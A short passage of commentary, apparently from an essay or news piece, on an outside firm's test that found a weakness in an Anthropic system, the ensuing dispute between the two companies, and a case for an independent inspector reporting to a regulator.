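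Cathedral's test shows that outside scrutiny is useful but can lead to disputes. Anthropic learned of a weakness because it had invited outsiders to look for one, but it then disagreed with them about what they had done and how much it mattered. An inspector with agreed access and a duty to report to a regulator could settle such a dispute. For now, the public has to choose between the accounts of two companies that each have a stake in the matter.
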